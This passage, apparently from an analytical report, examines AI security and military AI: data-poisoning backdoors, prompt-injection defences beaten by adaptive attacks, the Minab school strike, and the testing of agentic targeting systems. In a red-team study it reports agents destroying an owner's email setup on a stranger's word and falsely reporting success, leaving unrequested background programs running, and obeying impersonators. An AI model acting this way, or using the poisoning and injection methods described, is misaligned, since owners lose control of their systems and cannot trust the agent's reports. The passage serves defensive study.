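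Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not work at any of the four model sizes. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the number of poisoned documents had to grow in proportion to the data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. Controlling 0.1% of its data would have taken about 155,000.

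The team found much the same with two other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also taught Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, by poisoning the data for a later stage of training. Increasing the clean data in that stage from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

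The team tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of leading commercial models, although ExecutiveGov reported that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model of any size. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to implant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

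Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But getting text into the data may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

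Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to act before the defenders inspect the data and the finished model. This is a real advantage over the Go experiments, where the attacker acted last, but it only helps defenders who can find the poison. If documents average roughly 1,000 tokens, a filter for the largest model would have to pick out 250 poisoned documents from 260 million.

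### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues examined whether a backdoor can survive post-training and make a model take actions, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Then they used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

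The researchers tried two triggers. A rare string of characters works only if the attacker can place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary kind of file path can appear in the user's own request, so the attacker does not have to do anything more after the poisoning. For each test prompt containing a trigger, they ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it produced the attacker's command at least once:

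| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An agent with 32 chances to fail will look worse than an agent with one. If it produces the command with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^32. For that chance to average 92.7%, p must average at least 8%. For it to average 10.5%, p must average at least 0.35%. A rate of 8% would be alarming in any product, because a busy agent may encounter the same kind of file path hundreds of times.

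The attack also took far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the data is roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but the researchers trained only one model at that level. Making a model run a command therefore seems much harder than making it write gibberish. However, the larger models were easier to poison, and the researchers could not afford to test models as large as the ones companies sell.

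Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a separate set of normal command-line tasks, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of attempts.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger have to search for it. If the trigger is three words in a row, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester checking 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the output is gibberish but hard if it is a slightly slanted intelligence summary.

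A broad trigger makes an attack more flexible but also easier to find. The agents in Hu and colleagues' study reacted to file paths absent from the poisoned documents about as often as to paths that appeared in them, so testers could discover the attack by accident if their prompts included such paths. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a trigger that fires less often.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in finished models. Detectors can look for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers or search for an input that suddenly changes its behaviour. Armed forces have a particular interest in detecting backdoors because the Pentagon already uses commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform, as ExecutiveGov reports, and did not choose their training data.

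A person can sometimes spot poisoned data by looking at it. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a hypothetical enemy that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that a targeting model learns to identify them by the stars, and then leaves the stars off in war. An analyst who checked what all the training pictures had in common might notice the stars, but no analyst can check the billions of web pages in a language model's training data this way.

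Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to watch what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, which separate software or a person can check before it runs. This is a good defence against an agent that tries to install a hostile program, but it does little against a model that only writes text, because a misleading sentence looks like any other.

Data poisoning is a known unknown because developers know it could happen, but the attacker may be the only one who knows a particular trigger.

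### The Pravda network

Something like poisoning may already be happening on the open web. A Moscow-based network of about 150 websites called Pravda (no relation to the newspaper) published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network copies its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

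The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, calls the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) and describes the intent only as potential. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the stories about a third of the time.

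A false story can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or a live web search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about data that chatbots retrieve. The difference matters because a company can quickly block 150 websites from its search results, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has already learned.

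*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, offers a rival explanation based on data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have not covered. A search on such a topic returns whatever else exists, which may be propaganda. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern. They ran each chatbot four times in each city, which gave 416 answers.

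Only 21 of the answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim. Many of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, although about a third presented Pravda as one source among conflicting reports. Of the 34 answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's own very specific questions, and 20 were to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

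The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. A quick test described by UTS (2025), an Australian university, also found no Pravda links, though its author calls the test anecdotal.

The 5% figure is better documented than NewsGuard's figure of one third, but it is based on only 13 questions. Repeating each question 32 times shows how consistent the chatbots are, but gives little information about other questions. The two tests also used different chatbots, so neither figure reliably estimates how often an ordinary user would meet these claims.

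The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist can create a data void on purpose by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has a reason to cover, and then be the only source on it. Under either explanation, chatbots would then cite Pravda mainly on obscure subjects, so the pattern in the 34 citations is not enough to tell them apart. Lawfare likewise argues that some chatbot errors come from stories that seep into search results and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

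Neither test can show whether Pravda's articles changed a model during training, because many of the chatbots could search the web. Researchers could find out by switching off web search and putting the same questions to models trained before and after a story appeared. Until somebody does this, the best-supported conclusion is that propaganda sometimes reaches users through search.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

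Prompt injection also works through text that a model retrieves, but the text contains an instruction instead of a false claim. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which they took over a smart home system.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. If somebody types "delete all records" into the name field of a well-written payroll program, the program stores the text as a name. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions, and calculates the next token from the whole sequence.

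Developers can mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give some parts priority over others. But the model learns this priority from examples, so an attacker can look for wording on which it fails. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix. That is probably right about the model itself, although better training may make successful attacks rarer. Developers can still limit the harm through the design of the whole product, for example by preventing a model that reads strangers' emails from also sending money.

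### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many researchers have published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. They usually tested these defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of the defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their method in response. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, so the largest developers know the results.

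Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of attacks, for instance, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching stopped all but about 1%, and MetaSecAlign stopped all but 2%. The automated attacks in the new study proposed many candidate texts, scored how well each one worked, kept the best and revised them. They did far better:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
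|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
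| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to block suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret code to repeat and checks whether the incoming text stops it from doing so. The attackers got past this check in every case, and made a model do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

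The MELON defence depends partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. Secrecy lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, a larger benefit than it gave RAND's image classifier, but attacks still succeeded three times in four.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants found a successful attack every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the participants because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people against one program. But it shows that a defence can pass an automated test and still be beaten by a person with a good idea, as KataGo was by Kellin Pelrine.

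Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how much each attack cost. A defence that makes attacks slow and expensive may still be worth having. The researchers accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence secure if someone with a cluster of chips can beat it in a day.

The weakness of fixed tests did not surprise specialists, who had seen defences for image recognition fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues believe that language models were tested less well in this respect in 2025 than image classifiers had been a decade before. People who published defences for language models could therefore have found most of these failures by attacking their own work.

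Companies have since replaced some of the models in these tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones. *Agents of Chaos* provides some evidence on models from 2026, though it collected examples of failures and did not measure how often they occur.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messages and a lasting memory. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had accounts for email and the chat service Discord, a virtual machine where it could store files and run commands, and an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

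Shapira and colleagues twice say that this method is good at finding "unknown unknowns". They reason that a tester needs a great deal of evidence to show that a system is robust but only one example to show that it is vulnerable. They describe eleven cases, three of which developed in ways nobody had planned.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and she then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire email account, asked her to confirm, and then reset it.

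Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website and had to reinstall Ash's email software by hand. The researchers had prepared for a leak but had not expected an agent to destroy its owner's email setup on a stranger's approval and then wrongly report success. Whoever set up the email could have noticed the missing tool, but would have had trouble predicting what Ash would do without it.

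Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. The owner then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers later tried to create a real loop by asking two agents to keep answering each other, and the agents did so for at least nine days.

The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so it cost little. A more worrying side effect occurred when a researcher asked Ash to watch a file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping, a permanent change to the owner's computer that nobody had requested, and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems but left the programs running.

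Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner of an agent named Ash. In one chat channel, Ash compared the impostor's account number with the owner's and refused to cooperate. But the same impersonation later worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. Ash followed the impostor's orders to delete its memory and instructions and to give the impostor administrative access.

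The researchers were looking for impersonation, an obvious threat, but had not foreseen that a defence that worked in one conversation would disappear in the next. If they had stopped after the early impersonation attempts failed, they would have reported that the agent could recognise its owner. Including the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions would partly solve the problem on Discord, but other services may not offer a number that the agent can check.

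### Attacks that failed

*Agents of Chaos* also describes five cases in which the agents resisted or behaved better than the researchers expected. One agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. Agents refused to forge the sender of an email or alter stored emails, even after repeated attempts to persuade them.

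Some of this success was fragile. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor could have given the same reassuring answer.

In another case, a researcher asked the same two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent that had refused later warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to. The warning was a welcome surprise, but the different responses are a problem for testers, who would have predicted one agent's behavior wrongly if they had tested only the other.

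Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the researchers did not record every failed attempt. A commercial product with tighter limits would probably fail less often, since the researchers used early software with many faults, gave the agents unusually free access to their machines, and invited people to misuse the agents. The cases show what can go wrong when a model has memory, tools and several people giving it orders, including failures that a test of the model alone would miss.

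The agents ran on isolated machines, but some of their effects reached outside the laboratory. Ash posted about the deleted mailbox on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an outside agent put Ash on a list of wrongdoers. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in one of its security tests had probably attacked the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

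Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could prevent from those that may require a different design. Once somebody notices that a tool for deleting emails or a time limit on background programs is missing, a developer could add it fairly quickly. But an identity check would not make a model reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's text, so attacks that exploit this confusion are likely to continue after any single fix.

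## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

In early 2026 the US military was using a language model inside the software that helped its staff plan attacks on Iran. Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign, began on 28 February. That day two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry into the strike blame outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

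### What the software did and what people did

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected. The system now combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), its main functions are generating possible targets, matching them with weapons and assessing the damage afterwards.

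Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. Maven showed enemy positions on one shared picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposed a plan of attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officers had previously needed "eight or nine systems" for this work, but could now choose a target and assign a unit on one screen.

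Maven has included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024. Sources disagree about Claude's role. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other modules work together and makes them easier to use, but does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be partly right, since an officer who asks Claude for a ranked list may receive one that other modules produced.

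Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), praised "advanced AI tools" but did not name any, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

People take part in every stage of the usual targeting process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for individual units. Maven can shorten several of these steps, which keeps people involved but can leave them much less time.

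### Checking the reported figures

Official sources support the two figures that journalists most often repeat. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, which was the 38th day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also spoke of 38 days of major combat in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). With Cooper's figure of 5,500 for 11 March, the totals imply that the pace slowed:

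| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| To 11 March | 4,500 more | about 410 |
| To 6 April | 7,500 more | about 290 |

The 13,000 are targets, although the defence site War on the Rocks calls them "strikes". The two counts can differ a lot. An Israeli official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 6,000 Israeli strikes on 3,400 targets, or nearly two per target.

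War on the Rocks also writes that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. Maven probably did more to rank and assign sites already in the database than to find 1,000 new ones in a day. Caine said the opening attack followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Maven's speed would have mattered more for the 4,000 targets that Caine said American forces engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

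Another widely quoted but older comparison uses data from 2024 or before. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Military Times adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure how well the software recognised objects in images, not how many entries on a target list were correct or how well analysts did with Maven's help. Both the software and the models in it have changed since. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has closed.

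### The school at Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

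The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that, according to The New York Times, targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the image may have been older than reported, or nobody may have looked closely enough to see that the building had become a school.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with many others, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list took hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was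 at fault.

CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never required. The officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

According to these officials, the inquiry links the strike to outdated data and to people who relied on software for a check it was not doing. They do not claim that Maven mistook a school for a barracks or that the program malfunctioned. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people alone, arguing that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site it had already identified. In March, officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

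That reading is right about where the error began, since the wrong label predated the war, but it doesn't fully explain how the error survived. Staff who thought Maven was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves, while Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility, so each side could assume that the other would catch an old entry. A short trial before the war could have exposed this misunderstanding by putting 100 sites known to have changed use into the database and counting how many anyone flagged.

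The organisation could therefore have prevented the failure at Minab with knowledge it already had. The analyst had recorded the changes, and Semafor, citing Reuters, reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. There is no sign of Iranian deception. The failure came to light because children died, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The function may help, but it could also strengthen the habit that caused the failure unless users know how many bad entries it misses.

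In a harsher judgement in September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

The Pentagon's full report would let outsiders check the officials' account. Investigators independent of CENTCOM submitted their findings in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate had both drafted provisions to force its release. As of December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

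### How reliance grows

Staff can come to rely on targeting software without anyone deciding that they should. One cause is volume. The average time available to check a target is

reviewers × minutes each works / targets to check.

The table below is illustrative. It assumes that one reviewer checks each target and that each reviewer spends a 12-hour day doing only this. The team sizes match CENTCOM's civilian-harm team before and after the cuts, although that team never had the job of reviewing every target. The last row uses the Maven programme's claim, relayed by War on the Rocks, that targeting has reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

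| Targets to check in a day | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 21 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day) | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 (claimed by the programme) | 1.4 minutes | 9 seconds |

Suppose it takes half an hour to check a target by looking at a recent image and searching for the site's current use. Ten reviewers working 12-hour days could check 240 targets a day and finish 1,000 in just over four days. One reviewer would need six weeks. If planners had months to prepare the opening attack, the number of targets alone is a weak excuse for missing a school on the list. It is a much better explanation for mistakes with targets that appear during the fighting, which nobody can check in advance.

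Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed that a usually reliable computer can encourage it. A language model may make it worse, because it writes its recommendations in confident prose, with exact coordinates and a ranking. War on the Rocks notes that leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on one benchmark. Those results show that fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy, but they are a poor estimate of errors in Maven, where the model works with military databases instead of relying on memory.

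Experience may even reinforce the habit of approving targets without checking them. If one target in 100 were wrong, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time but would let through 130 mistakes over 13,000 targets. Few of those mistakes would be as visible as Minab. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the database lists as a weapons store, the reviewer may never learn that the entry was wrong.

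Manual skills also fade without use. The Atlantic Council's March 2026 study *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that people risk losing skills as they hand more tasks to machines. A planner who has always built target lists in Maven may not know where the older databases disagree or how long a proper check should take. During an outage, the headquarters might have the authority to return to manual work but too few people who can do it.

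Finally, many units come to depend on the same system. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's AI office as a permanent programme, which gives it steadier funding. Five people told The Washington Post that Israel's military uses Maven too. An error in a shared database or model can reach several headquarters at once, as one software fault affected all of Waymo's cars. Two headquarters may agree on a target only because both read the same database entry.

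Using several models reduces this risk somewhat. On 1 May the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies authorised to supply leading models for its most secret networks. This followed its dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. But more models require more testing, and all of the models may use the same outdated record.

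### Thirty days to deploy, half the testers

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules unless the law requires them. War on the Rocks supports faster adoption and considers many of those barriers overdue for removal, but argues that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys.

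The department's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had already lost about half its staff. Hegseth ordered the cut in May 2025 and allowed seven days to carry it out. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. A smaller office for responsible AI began developing clearer tests in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work. The Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks that vendors provide.

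National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for deploying new models within a month. It also makes assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. It directs officials to create standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, but it names no office to take charge of assurance and allocates no money to it. The memorandum also directs the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how the department may use their technology.

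A 30-day limit allows time for useful tests, but not for proof of high reliability. If testers ran 100 realistic, independent trials a day for 30 days and saw no failures, the rule of three means the results would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or 13 failures in 13,000 uses. If each of the eight suppliers releases a new version every three months, testers receive one every 11 days on average and must start the count again. They can save time by focusing on what changed, but they may then miss faults that the change caused elsewhere.

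### The case for speed

Cooper argues that commanders who sort information in seconds can act before the enemy reacts. A missile launcher may move within minutes, so its correct location is useless an hour later. Hitting Iran's forces quickly and repeatedly also left them less chance to rebuild. Caine said that by 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. At least seven American service members had died by then, including some killed in Kuwait by an Iranian drone, and destroying launchers sooner could have saved others.

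Advocates can also point to the dangers of slow adoption. Security approval for a single system can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a model may be several versions out of date. People working by hand also make mistakes. In the Minab case, an analyst's note went unread for years because two databases did not exchange information. The Decoder observes that AI is supposed to close such gaps, and a system that found the note and attached it to the target could have saved the school.

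This is a strong case for using AI to sort information, but weaker evidence for the 30-day rule. Iranian attacks could have declined because of AI, the number of American aircraft, good intelligence or an Iranian decision to save missiles. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes. The case for speed also varies by target. A school building does not move, so taking another day to check it would have done little harm to the campaign unless the attack depended on hitting everything at once.

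### The critics' case

Critics worry that the human decision Cooper promised will become a formality. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told The National, in remarks Klare quotes, that people may rely on the system too much and stop double-checking its recommendations. Defense One argues that at Minab, targets were selected faster than people could validate the steps behind the selection. It also questions whether hitting targets faster served a clear strategy, since a military can strike efficiently without explaining how destroying the targets will achieve the war's aims.

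Cuts to civilian protection strengthen this criticism. In 2025, the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. Current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian-harm work (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). The assistant might let a small team check more sites, but if it uses the same databases as Maven, it may repeat their errors, and a one-person team would have little time to catch them.

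The critics have the better evidence on checking, but Minab was one strike among 13,000 targets, so it cannot show how often AI-assisted targeting fails. The other civilian casualties may have had other causes. A fair test would compare the share of mistaken strikes with and without Maven, for similar targets under similar time pressure. The Pentagon may have the data for this comparison, but it has not published one.

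### Deterrence, attribution and escalation

The error at Minab occurred without enemy interference. An opponent who learned how much a headquarters relied on its software could try to cause such errors, or switch the software off at a critical moment. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND Europe for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks of this kind could affect trust, attribution, escalation and the credibility of a country's threats. It observes that most research on AI and strategic stability considers AI systems that work, and pays little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts them.

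Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that a threatened response will come and will succeed. If a country's response depends on AI, an enemy who thinks it can blind or mislead that system has less to fear and may want to strike before the weakness is repaired. The defender has trouble restoring the enemy's belief, because demonstrating how well the system resists attack may reveal how it works. Old methods that staff still practise help, since an enemy gains less from disabling a system the defender can do without.

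The Atlantic Council finds that military AI creates the same kinds of vulnerabilities as existing cyber risks, but that the consequences of interference change once commanders cannot see, decide or act well without the system. It considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because enemies can deceive them and they make errors under pressure. This fits Minab, where staff's beliefs about the software were the weakest point.

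Attribution is harder because complex systems also fail by accident. Suppose a targeting system has 20 serious accidental failures a year and enemies cause one more. An official who blames an enemy for a given failure will be right about 5% of the time. If enemies cause ten in a year of crisis, the official will be right a third of the time, which is still a poor basis for retaliation. Good records of ordinary failures would help investigators recognise an unusual one. But the Pentagon's investigators spent months tracing an error in American databases that no enemy had tried to hide, and leaders in a crisis might have only hours.

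Escalation probably depends more on the damage an attack does than on the technology used. At a workshop held by the Atlantic Council and the office of NATO's chief scientist, participants considered a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred responding with diplomacy and electronic warfare to using missiles, bombs or cyber operations. They regarded a nuclear explosion intended to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. The study concludes that AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, and that targets and casualties matter more.

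What experts say in a workshop, with time to talk, is weak evidence of what leaders would do under attack. The workshop's conclusion is still plausible for deliberate decisions, since a government that has lost a city will care little whether AI guided the missile. It is less reassuring about mistakes. If poisoned or outdated data causes a country to send a missile into a neighbour's barracks, the damage is real, and the neighbour will have to decide how to respond before anyone can establish why it happened.

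## Fielding systems whose failures cannot all be listed

Armed forces will field AI systems before anyone has found all the ways they can fail. They have to decide how much trust the test results justify and how to limit the damage when that trust proves misplaced. The Pentagon faces both decisions with Agent Network, which it launched on 25 June 2026. The network's agents are AI programs that use tools and carry out a series of steps on their own. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents do not select or strike targets autonomously, and the Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Early uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches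 Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon eventually wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how much confidence such testing could justify. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

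### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system in service. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, the claim might be that an agent will report at least 95% of the ships entering a strait. The evidence might be that the agent reported 980 of 1,000 ships in last year's recordings. The argument must include reasons to expect that this year's ships, sensors and opponents will be similar enough for the result to hold.

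Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for agents. A programme can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in service. They sort the eight assumptions into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's inputs, actions and connections in advance | It chooses which sources to search and which tools to use |
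| Stability | The system in service behaves like the one they tested | It remembers earlier work, and repeated runs differ |
| Composability | Evidence about the parts is a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and step in | It may act faster than the operator can check |

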